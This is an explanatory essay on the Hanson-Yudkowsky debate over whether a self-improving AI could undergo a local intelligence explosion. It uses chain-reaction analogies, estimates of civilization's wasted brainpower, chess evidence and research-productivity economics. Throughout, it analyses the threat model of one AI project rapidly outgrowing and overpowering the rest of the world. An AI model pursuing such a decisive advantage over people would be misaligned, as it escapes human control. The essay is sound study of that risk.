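# How efficiently human civilization turns intelligence into progress, and what that implies for AI

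## The dispute over an intelligence explosion before 2013

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. People who take the idea seriously disagree about how fast it would run and whether it would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. In a local intelligence explosion, also called "foom", a single project outgrows the rest of the world. Much of the argument is about human history, because the record of science, technology and economic growth is the main evidence about how thinking turns into progress. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the matter for years and interpreted that record very differently.

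### Good's idea and the question of returns

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest human. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

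This shows that a loop exists, but not that it leads to large gains. A machine slightly better than its designers might find one slight improvement, then a smaller one, and then nothing worth having. Good's argument needed a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers later called the "proportionality thesis", on which a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, then treated the size of the gains as the real problem and framed it as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Cognitive reinvestment means using the gains from thinking to improve the thinker, through better algorithms, more hardware or more speed. The question is how much extra thinking ability each round of reinvestment produces, and whether that is enough to sustain the next round.

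He explained this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists describe such a pile by k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. For AI, k is the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible. Counting the first improvement, the total is then 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. If k is 0.5, the total approaches 2 improvements, and if k is 0.9, it approaches 10, after which progress stops. If k is above 1, the total keeps growing until something outside the series changes k.

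The delay between rounds matters as much as the size of k. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, slowly enough for his team to watch it for 28 minutes and shut it down. It was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Counting only the "prompt" neutrons, which fission releases immediately, k was 0.9946, too low to sustain a reaction. If the prompt figure had been 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that must wait for a new chip factory before it can improve again resembles Fermi's pile, while one that can rewrite its own software or rent more servers the same day resembles the faster reaction.

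Yudkowsky said that he did not intend the reactor as an argument by analogy. Fermi could calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical because physicists understood uranium atoms, but nobody had a comparable understanding of cognitive algorithms. The reactor therefore provides terms for discussing the question, but no evidence about the answer. Yudkowsky sketched three possible answers and an argument someone might make for each.

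If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an effort w might return only log(w). Reinvesting that return adds almost nothing. If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is natural, the first return is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and the third is the same as the second to three decimals. In this world, engineers might build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would do less interesting work than he did because the easy discoveries are gone, and a million copies would achieve little more than one.

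"Intelligence combustion" is the case where k is slightly above 1. The world economy already consists of clever agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades without collapsing or exploding. On this argument, moving from brains to silicon would change little. One AI would contribute little compared with seven billion people, so AI progress would still come mostly from the rest of the world, and growth would shift smoothly to a higher rate. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

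A full intelligence explosion requires a prompt k well above 1, which Yudkowsky himself expected. Farming, science and computers all brought large returns, but people could not use those returns to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself. He also pointed out that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to find. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is also evidence about natural selection, which searches for designs quite differently from an engineer.

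### The debates of 2008 and 2011

Yudkowsky had founded the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University after nine years as a computer researcher. In late 2008 they argued about an intelligence explosion in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, and in June 2011 they debated it in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the 2011 debate, and a summary by Kaj Sotala.

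They started with a good deal in common. Both thought that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it "friendly". They differed modestly over the route. Hanson expected whole-brain emulation to succeed first, meaning that engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly. (Today's leading systems fit neither picture well. Nobody scanned a brain to make them, and programmers wrote the training procedure and left most of the abilities to emerge from data.)

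Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Sotala's summary gives Hanson's probability as under 1% and Yudkowsky's as over 10%. Both figures come from a November 2008 post by Hanson, and the second is his impression of Yudkowsky's view ("he seems to put it as over 10%"). The figures are rough, and they are closer together than the tone of the debate might suggest. At Jane Street, Hanson said that somebody ought to be working on the scenario.

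The debate at Jane Street was about whether those who start an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 to 40 beforehand. Afterwards it favoured Hanson's by 33 to 32, and many more people were undecided. Hanson remarked that the result probably reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

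### Hanson's account of progress

Hanson opened the 2008 exchange with the case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a tight loop of self-improvement lets a small group pull far ahead of everyone else, this team should have had a chance. Instead Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

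He generalized this in ["Debating Yudkowsky"], the summary of his position that he posted after the 2011 debate.

Hanson wrote there that, according to research on innovation, most value comes from many small innovations. Widely useful ones are rarer and usually need many small supporting ones before they work. Because intelligence covers nearly every mental task, he saw no reason to expect one or two insights to improve all of it at once.

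On this view, a mind's ability comes mostly from its content (the facts, routines and strategies it holds) and only secondarily from its architecture, or general design. Hanson compared minds to cities. Few people would move to a better-planned New York built in the desert, because the existing city's value lies in the people and businesses already there. He also drew on the work of Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, a self-modifying program that Yudkowsky admired. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI learned slowly because it had so little knowledge, and he went on to build Cyc, a huge hand-entered store of common knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that Cyc worked less well than Eurisko had. Hanson replied that Cyc might not contain enough knowledge yet, but this was a weak reply because it would excuse almost any failure.

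Yudkowsky's best counterexample was the human brain. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people, and only about five million years of evolution separate the two species, yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science. A small change in design seems to have produced an enormous gain. Hanson thought the gain came from culture. Language let people keep and pass on knowledge that had previously been lost when its owner died, but the benefit came only once enough knowledge had accumulated. Both accounts fit the case, and both could be true, since a small change in the brain could have made culture possible. Hanson's stronger objection was that a machine in a basement would need a series of such design gains to overtake a world that already has language, libraries and several billion people.

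Hanson read the rest of history in the same way. Growth rates have made three sudden and lasting jumps, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. According to "Debating Yudkowsky", each jump made the population that its pioneers could support grow faster, but did not immediately make it larger. Hanson inferred that the main cause each time was a better way of spreading innovations. The gains have also become more evenly shared. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely, whereas in several regions invading farmers made up only about 20–50% of the later population, because the locals learned to farm too. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but did not pull very far ahead of the rest of Western Europe.

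Hanson still held this view in 2019. In an interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the probability of foom was above zero but that many people still overestimated it. He also said that most innovation is "lots of little things", though examples of single large innovations transforming a system's performance could change his mind.

### Whether a self-improving AI differs from a self-improving team

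Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. If a team makes a tool 50% better and the tool accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team gains 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half, the team gains 25%. A word processor helps with typing but doesn't change the brain that thinks of the sentences, whereas an AI that rewrites its own algorithms is working on the part that accounts for most of its performance.

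The statistician Olle Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing overall but was not sure that this reply succeeded. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, Häggström (2013) supposed that writing takes up 2% of research and that an AI's own thinking would take up 90%. He asked whether the second loop might fizzle out like the first, only later, once everything other than the AI's thinking became the bottleneck. If the 90% became instantaneous and the other 10% stayed as it was, research would go only ten times faster. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires the AI to speed up the remaining tenth too, by finding better ways to run experiments or build equipment. It might, but the existence of the loop doesn't establish that it would.

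### The quarrel over reference classes

The dispute rested on a disagreement about how to reason about something that has never happened. Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view, which means finding a class of similar past events and predicting that the new case will go roughly as they did. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by picturing this year's plans in detail.

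Yudkowsky accepted the finding about shopping but objected that the method fails when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. He thought a sure sign of this was that everyone proposed a different "obvious" reference class. Hanson chose the great economic transitions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. An online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky called the resulting arguments "reference class tennis" and complained that he did not know how to continue once two people had each proposed a class.

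Yudkowsky wanted a model of causes instead, and drew on the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that a regularity can break when its causes change. In the 1970s, a long-observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment shifted when the US Federal Reserve tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Yudkowsky argued that engineers produce Moore's law, and that every engineer so far has had neurons running at the same speed. If engineers ran a million times faster, he thought, it would be very odd for the next generation of chips still to take eighteen months.

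Hanson's fullest answer came in "Foom Debate, Again", a post from February 2013. He denied believing in one true analogy, but said past transitions gave him "a useful, if weak, data-driven prior". When Yudkowsky had asked him in 2008 how surprised he would be if the series broke down, he put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. He distrusted reasoning from newly invented concepts that nobody had tested on ordinary cases. He thought the economics literature was the right place to look for concepts, because economists have spent decades studying how large systems expand their general abilities. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor in growth, but said that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years and overall growth had jumped only three times.

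Each man had found a real weakness in the other's method. Häggström, speaking as a statistician, thought that three jumps were too few, and the mechanism behind them too unclear, to be confident that the pattern would continue. Yudkowsky's causal argument gives strong reason to think that much faster researchers should make faster progress. It is much less useful for estimating how much faster, as he admitted, and it doesn't address whether one project would keep the gains to itself.

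### Fast growth without a single winner

Hanson forecast more dramatic economic growth than almost any of his colleagues did. Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models two million years of estimated world output as three eras of steady growth. In his preferred version, output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting era and every 909 years in the farming era, and the doubling time in the industrial era is still approaching 6.3 years. If a fourth era sped up growth by as much as earlier ones had, the economy would double in roughly two weeks.

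Hanson's later article, *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), gives a range of a week to a month for the economy's doubling time, while Yudkowsky reports Hanson's forecast as a month to a year. In the 2008 article, Hanson starts from an economy that doubles every 15 years and expects growth to speed up between 60 and 250 times, which works out to a doubling time of about three weeks to three months. The differences show how imprecise such numbers are, though any of these growth rates would be extraordinary.

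The mechanism in the IEEE Spectrum article doesn't require machines smarter than people. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so human labour is the scarce input that limits everything else. Once machines can do most mental work, firms can copy a trained worker instead of spending decades raising and educating one. The cost of workers then falls as fast as the cost of computing, and the growing economy provides more money and more users for better computers, which speeds growth further.

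Hanson expected these gains to spread because firms buy from one another, copy one another and hire one another's staff. He doubted that the leading emulation project could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals, and thought the revenue from selling its product early would be too tempting to refuse. Both men expected machine intelligence to bring very rapid change, but they disagreed about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world, which supplies it.

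Yudkowsky had accepted that if a project creates only 1% of the progress it uses and takes the rest from outside, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its progress by just 0.5%. A local intelligence explosion therefore requires an AI that can replace most of what the outside world contributes. That seems impossible for one machine unless the world contributes much less than its population suggests, as Yudkowsky argued in 2013.

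## The 2013 argument that civilization uses little of its brainpower, and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky began by estimating the total computing power of human brains, which he thought was a badly misleading measure of humanity's power. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 1,000 connections, called synapses, that fire about 100 times a second. If each firing counts as one operation, a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, and seven billion brains perform about 7 × 10²⁵, which he rounded to 10²⁶. Someone who measured humanity's power this way would conclude that an AI with much less computing power could not compete.

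He argued that very little of humanity's total brainpower goes into scientific work. Civilization's net efficiency is the share of that total that is effectively applied to a given scientific problem. If that share is tiny, an AI would need much less brainpower than the total to match civilization's work on the problem.

### Where the brainpower goes

John von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than anyone else's, so Yudkowsky inferred that 10²⁶ operations a second could in principle support at least seven billion von Neumanns in telepathic contact. Our civilization plainly achieves less than they would, but the comparison doesn't show how much less.

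He then listed the ways civilization leaves brainpower unused. Most people are not scientists or engineers, and most scientists and engineers work on something other than the problem in question. Researchers spend many years in school learning what other people already know, whereas an AI could copy a trained mind. They also sleep and spend part of the working day on other things. Even while a scientist is thinking about the problem, much of the brain is busy with something else. Some professionals may never contribute anything important to their field.

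People waste still more brainpower when they combine their efforts. They share ideas through speech and other slow channels, so each listener has to reconstruct the idea, and much of the same thinking is repeated. Scientific bureaucracies discard some useful contributions and steer able people towards less important problems. Finally, the brain did not evolve to do science, so even a scientist's best insights probably take far more operations than a mind designed for the job would need.

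Some of these losses are much easier to estimate than others. A 40-hour week uses about a quarter of the available hours, a fourfold loss. Nobody knows what fraction of professionals contribute nothing, and Yudkowsky said only that "it is possible" that some do. The loss from the poor fit between brains and science could be a factor of millions or almost nothing.

### The evidence from chess

Yudkowsky's main example of people combining their brainpower badly was a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov, the world's top player, and a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and several strong young players advised them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky thought the team had played far better than its best members could have alone. Even so, voters with roughly 10¹⁸ synapses between them had lost to one man with 10¹⁴.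 They could not copy Kasparov's skill, or even one another's, and could exchange ideas only in words.

He later added a note that Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum during the game, while the team had no access to Kasparov's thinking. He said this weakened the evidence "substantially". Other problems are that Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players and that the team used chess programs. Later computer analysis also showed that the game was a theoretical draw until the team's 54th move, so a different vote on that move might have saved the draw.

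The team also became better at combining its efforts as the game went on. One of the advisers, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, kept a shared tree of everyone's analysis, which reduced duplicated work. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. The benefit of the shared tree supports Yudkowsky's view that duplication wastes effort, but it also shows that better organization can recover some of the loss. Relying on one person had a drawback, since Krush also recommended the losing 54th move.

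Later games of this kind had mixed results. In 2024 the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a team of around 70,000 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, drew with a team of more than 143,000 that had five coaches. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS, reports that the team nearly made a serious mistake on move five, when 35% voted for a move that would have lost a piece. The team avoided it by about 700 votes.

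Chess is a bad test of how well people do science together, even though a crowd that size drawing with one man still looks like poor scaling. Strong players often draw, so a team much better than Carlsen might have had the same result. A team also has to agree on each move, whereas scientists can split up and work on different problems.

Yudkowsky also used chess to estimate how much of a single brain's computing power is useful for a given problem. Kasparov examined about two moves a second against IBM's computer Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second (Yudkowsky's figure is two billion). Kasparov won their match in 1996 and narrowly lost the rematch in 1997, so his brain must have been doing much useful pattern recognition in parallel. But the later program Deep Rybka 3 played far better than Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations a second. Using the estimate of 10¹⁶ operations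 a second for a brain, Kasparov needed about 3.6 million times as many. People are even less efficient at multiplying whole numbers, which a pocket calculator does better than anyone. Yudkowsky guessed that the brain's efficiency at science is between its efficiency at chess and at multiplication.

That range is very wide, and both ends come from narrow tasks with exact rules. Programmers had spent decades finding shortcuts for chess, and nobody in 2013 had a comparable program for science. A general-purpose AI would probably also need far more operations to play chess than a dedicated chess program. Brains are at a disadvantage in science only to the extent that the AI's design suits science better than theirs does.

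### Why more scientists seem to add so little

Yudkowsky's broadest evidence was his impression of history. He thought the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the number of scientists had grown vastly. An extra decade seemed to add much more to progress than extra people did. He admitted that he had only a distant grasp of most fields.

He considered two explanations that reflect fairly well on scientists. One is that problems get harder at about the same rate as fields add people. He found this plausible for the chip maker Intel, which plans its products years ahead and can hire as many people as the work requires. He couldn't see how it would happen across science as a whole, where funding depends on politics and nobody matches the number of researchers to the difficulty of the problems. This objection isn't very strong, because he thought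 progress was constant only to within "a small factor", so the two rates would need to match only roughly.

The other explanation is that discoveries have to happen in order. Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity, and Intel has not tried to develop new chips in half the time by doubling its research staff. Yudkowsky accepted that, under either explanation, running an AI on more hardware would scale little better than adding human scientists does. But if discoveries have to happen in order, an AI that thinks faster would still have an advantage. At 100 steps a second, a brain can take about nine million sequential steps in a day, while a single processor in 2013 could take about 10¹⁴.

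Yudkowsky's other explanations concern people and their institutions. One draws on the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new theory wins because its opponents eventually die, a process that hiring more scientists does not speed up. Yudkowsky also proposed a "hero theory", on which an organization has room for only one to five people who matter, and everyone else senses that the places are taken and stops trying. This would explain why a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a company of ten thousand, but he conceded that the mechanism was not overwhelmingly plausible. He also wondered whether institutions can train people to publish papers but not to be scientists, which may depend on unwritten skills handed down in a few old research traditions. As a possible sign of this, he noted that China graduated more PhDs than any other country but did not yet dominate technology.

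Yudkowsky favoured the explanations that blame human institutions, and thought a single AI would not necessarily share their problems. He said twice that the sociology of science was not really his field. His choice of explanation matters a great deal to the argument, because an AI could avoid waste caused by human institutions but would face the same difficult problems as everyone else. He had no data to settle the matter, though economists have since tried to measure it.

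### What the discounts add up to

Yudkowsky concluded that the computing power civilization effectively applies to the problems that matter "may well be within easy range" of a moderately well-funded project. If so, the project could buy that much for its AI, and the AI would not need to visibly earn more money first. He suspected the true figure was "actually quite low", even without fundamentally new algorithms.

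He never multiplied his discounts together. The table below does so with invented round numbers, purely as an illustration.

| Illustrative discount | Factor | Operations a second remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All human brains | none | 10²⁶ |
| People working on the problem | 1 in 100,000 | 10²¹ |
| Researchers who make useful progress | 1 in 10 | 10²⁰ |
| Hours spent directly on the problem | 1 in 10 | 10¹⁹ |
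| Share of the brain working on it | 1 in 10 | 10¹⁸ |
| Losses from schooling, slow communication and bureaucracy | 1 in 10 | 10¹⁷ |
| Brains' poor fit for science, compared with the AI | 1 in 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |

The answer is 10¹⁴, or 1% of the original estimate for a single brain. But changing the guesses behind the first and last discounts can move it by a factor of a billion. If one person in 1,000 contributes (counting teachers, toolmakers and researchers in neighbouring fields) and the AI is no better suited to science than a brain, the answer rises to 10¹⁹, hundreds of times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2013. If one person in a million contributes and brains are a million times less efficient than the AI, it falls to 10¹⁰, about the speed of Deep Blue in 1997.

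Multiplying the discounts also exaggerates the loss if they overlap. For example, a researcher may make no useful progress because a bureaucracy discarded the work, and the table counts that loss twice. Before the last discount, the table reduces about 70,000 researchers to the equivalent of seven brains thinking about nothing else, which seems harsh.

The units are also hard to compare. A synapse firing is an electrical and chemical event, while a computer's operation might be adding two numbers, and nobody knows exactly how many operations it takes to do the work of one firing. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four estimation methods for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would be enough to perform tasks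 as well as a brain, given the right software. One of his methods gave a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

Carlsmith's central figure is only ten times lower than Yudkowsky's, but the range is wide enough to change the total by a factor of 10,000. The condition about software matters even more, because a project could buy all the computing power it needed and still not know how to make it do science.

### Hanson's question about the rest of the world

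In 2014, after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson asked how one small project could innovate faster than a world "trying the best it can to usefully innovate". Bostrom had listed several advantages of digital minds over human ones, and Hanson replied that all software shares them. He also argued that if better software makes it easier to write still better software, the project's rivals benefit too, and that the project would lose income by keeping its improvements secret.

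Hanson compared the idea to what someone in the year 1000 might imagine after hearing that "industry" was coming and would involve iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in a city square. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson's account of innovation implies that superintelligence will too.

Hanson's claim that the world is doing its best makes more sense as a point about incentives, since a world that wastes almost all its brainpower is hardly doing its best in the ordinary sense. Firms can already profit from finding better ways to innovate, so the waste that remains is probably hard to remove. In a related passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that research today may be underfunded, "but not vastly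 so", and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. When a reader complained that the sources cited in the book were often much weaker than its assertions, Muehlhauser agreed. The passage is only a partial answer to Yudkowsky, because society could spend about the right amount on research and still waste most of that money.

Yudkowsky's paper contains some answers to Hanson's question. Unlike the World Team, an AI could copy its skills, so it would not have to educate each new copy. It could also devote more of its thinking to science. A repetitive job ties up a whole human brain, whereas an AI could earn money at simple tasks with a small part of its computing power and use the rest for research. Yudkowsky expected Hanson to ask why other AIs would not compete for those jobs and drive down the pay. He replied that if one AI were well ahead of the others, it could still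 devote a much larger share of its computing power to science. But this assumes that one project is already ahead, which Hanson doubted.

Copying has the same limitation. It helps explain why AIs might outdo human researchers, but every AI project could do it. One project would pull far ahead only if the others could not use its discoveries. Yudkowsky pointed out that early humans kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not cross into the other species. In contrast, China's economy was growing faster than Australia's in 2013 because it could import knowledge others had already produced. AI projects might resemble the separate species if their designs were too different to share improvements, or if the leading projects stopped publishing.

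He also thought that a large enough return on self-improvement would produce a single winner regardless of other factors, because a rival a few days behind would have no time to catch up. He leaned towards this outcome, but he acknowledged that sharing had sped up progress in open-source chess programs. This and Hanson's arguments had made him take more seriously the possibility that no single winner would emerge.

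In 2023 Hanson also argued that a system that suddenly became more powerful than the rest of the world would have to be "extremely capable at managing its now-enormous internal coordination problems". Large organizations already struggle with such problems, and their leaders often enrich themselves at the expense of owners and customers. An AI made of millions of copies might waste much of its effort for similar reasons.

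Yudkowsky had addressed part of this ten years earlier, in a footnote about whether large minds must split into quarrelling pieces. He thought people who expected this were mostly projecting from humans, who evolved selfish preferences. The cells of a brain share one set of genes and do not seem to fight over its goals, and insect colonies cooperate in much the same way. This is a reasonable answer about conflicting aims, though it assumes the copies would want the same things. It does not cover the overhead of communication. Copies with identical goals would still have to divide up the work, report their results and avoid repeating one another's mistakes. Yudkowsky himself wrote that processors with slow connections waste computing power reconstructing one another's work.

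### Matching civilization and accelerating beyond it

Suppose Yudkowsky was right about the waste and an AI could avoid all of it. If only a millionth of humanity's brainpower reaches a problem, an AI that had the same total brainpower and used all of it on that problem would apply a million times as much effort. That could put one project far ahead. But the project could make this gain only once, because no waste would be left to remove. Further gains would have to come from better algorithms, more hardware or more speed, and we can't infer how hard those would be to achieve from how wasteful human research is.

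The AI might also have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky noted that astronomers already use every minute of telescope time, so thinking twice as fast would mostly leave them waiting for data. He compared the time needed to build new instruments to the delayed neutrons that slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile enough to control it. He thought most fields were different, because most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are limited more by researchers' time than by equipment. Mathematics hardly needs equipment, and AI agents have since made major discoveries there.

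Even where progress depends only on thinking, an AI that matched civilization would not necessarily improve itself faster and faster. Suppose that the world's AI researchers improve AI by 10% a year, and that someone builds an AI that is as productive at research as all of them combined. Working alone, it takes a year to make itself 10% better. If each further 10% improvement takes the same effort, the second takes about eleven months and the third about ten, so progress accelerates. If each improvement takes 10% more effort than the last, each still takes a year, and progress continues at the old rate. If each takes 20% more effort, the second takes about thirteen months and the third about fourteen, so progress slows down.

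## Measuring whether research is slowed by waste or by harder problems

François Chollet, the programmer who created the Keras neural network toolkit, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017) that the history of science shows how fast a self-improving system progresses. He saw civilization as such a system, because each discovery gives people tools for making the next, yet he thought science had advanced at a steady pace. In his view, physics progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He expected self-improving AI to meet similar bottlenecks and progress just as steadily.

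Yudkowsky answered nine days later in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which his institute, MIRI, published. He "broadly" agreed about recent history, though he objected that world economic output has grown exponentially. But he blamed the steady pace on "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot" and did not expect a single unified AI to have that problem. Chollet had also pointed out that researchers need ever more training and work in ever narrower fields. Yudkowsky replied, as he had in 2013, that AIs could copy knowledge instead of relearning it. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, AI might progress fifty times faster.

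Both men therefore accepted that each researcher produces less and less scientific progress, but they disagreed about why, and neither offered data. Yudkowsky wrote that people are "mostly just doing science wrong" and left the explanation for a longer discussion.

Chollet (2012) had earlier tried to explain the pattern with a simulation in *The Singularity is not coming*. The simulation has 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, each able to put in the same amount of effort, and make the best discoveries that remain. On average, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that discovery gets exponentially harder, and that growth in the number of scientists only offsets this.

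His own numbers don't fit an exponential decline, in which each result would be smaller than the one before by the same proportion. The second researcher achieves 39% as much as the first, but the third achieves 79% as much as the second. The total comes closer to growing with the square root of the number of researchers, which would make the three contributions 801, 332 and 255. If that continued while effort grew exponentially, knowledge would also grow exponentially, at half the rate, until the discoveries began to run out.

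In his second model, of an AI that rewrites itself, Chollet assumes that each discovery is worth a fixed proportion less than the one before. This caps the total gain, so the AI must eventually stagnate. He told readers to treat the model as something they had read "on a random blog".

### The fall in research productivity

The economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so a better-paid researcher counts for more.

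The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law predicts, but by the end of the period studied, this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures technology across the whole US economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. Research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s while growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year, which halves it every 14 years.

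They found that research productivity had declined almost everywhere they looked, including in crop yields, medicine and individual firms. Böeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method to firms in China and Germany and also found declines. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviewed this work alongside evidence from other papers and concluded that innovation does mostly get harder.

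The result depends on treating a doubling as the same amount of progress wherever it starts. Adding a million transistors to a modern chip improves it by a tiny percentage, but in 1975 it would have been an enormous advance. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity has soared. Percentages make more sense for economic growth, but it isn't obvious that they are right for physics, and Chollet was thinking of something closer to the absolute amount that people understand.

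Other researchers dispute the decline itself. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), critics argue that the measurement is flawed, that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, or that technologies have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. The same paper counts at least five measures of research productivity and notes that they do not rise and fall together. The blog Nintil asks whether some companies in the data got worse at research. If so, Bloom and colleagues' title would be misleading, because the ideas would be no harder to find than before.

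### Why growth figures cannot separate waste from difficulty

Economists usually describe research with an equation that goes back to work by Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a version of it for AI. With a constant added for general efficiency, it is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research effort, for example the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive researchers are in general.

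The duplication exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases when more people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises progress by only 41%, because their work overlaps and they get in each other's way.

The difficulty exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is above 0, the percentage rate falls unless research effort keeps growing.

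The different kinds of waste enter the equation in different places:

| What holds research back | Where it enters | Does it lower long-run growth? |
|---|---|---|
| A constant loss, such as a third of every week spent on paperwork | Lowers δ | No |
| Researchers who contribute nothing | Lower the effective L | Only if their share keeps rising |
| Overlapping and duplicated work | Lowers λ | Yes |
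| Problems that get harder as technology advances | Raise β | Yes |

To see why a constant loss makes no difference to long-run growth, divide both sides of the equation by A. The growth rate of technology is then δ · L^λ · A^(−β). For this rate to stay steady, the boost from growing effort has to cancel the drag from growing difficulty exactly. In percentage terms, λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

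growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L = λ/β

This ratio is the returns to research, or how many times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It does not depend on δ. A civilization that always wasted 99% of its research effort would have worse technology than one that wasted nothing, but in the long run its technology would grow at the same rate.

Steady growth also reveals only the ratio of λ to β, which many pairs of values share. Suppose that the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 1%, so the ratio is 0.25. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of global research effort at less than 5% a year, so 4% is realistic.) These figures fit a λ of 0.5 and a β of 2, which would mean that researchers' work overlaps moderately and problems get harder quickly. They fit a λ of 0.2 and a β of 0.8 equally well, which would mean that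 researchers' work overlaps heavily and problems get harder much more slowly.

Better organization would help much more in the second case than in the first. Eliminating all the overlap would raise λ to 1, and technology would eventually grow by 2% a year instead of 1% in the first case, and by 5% in the second. Removing a constant loss would do less. If δ doubled, growth would jump to 2% and then slide back to 1%. Technology would end up 41% higher than it otherwise would have been in the first case, and 2.4 times as high in the second.

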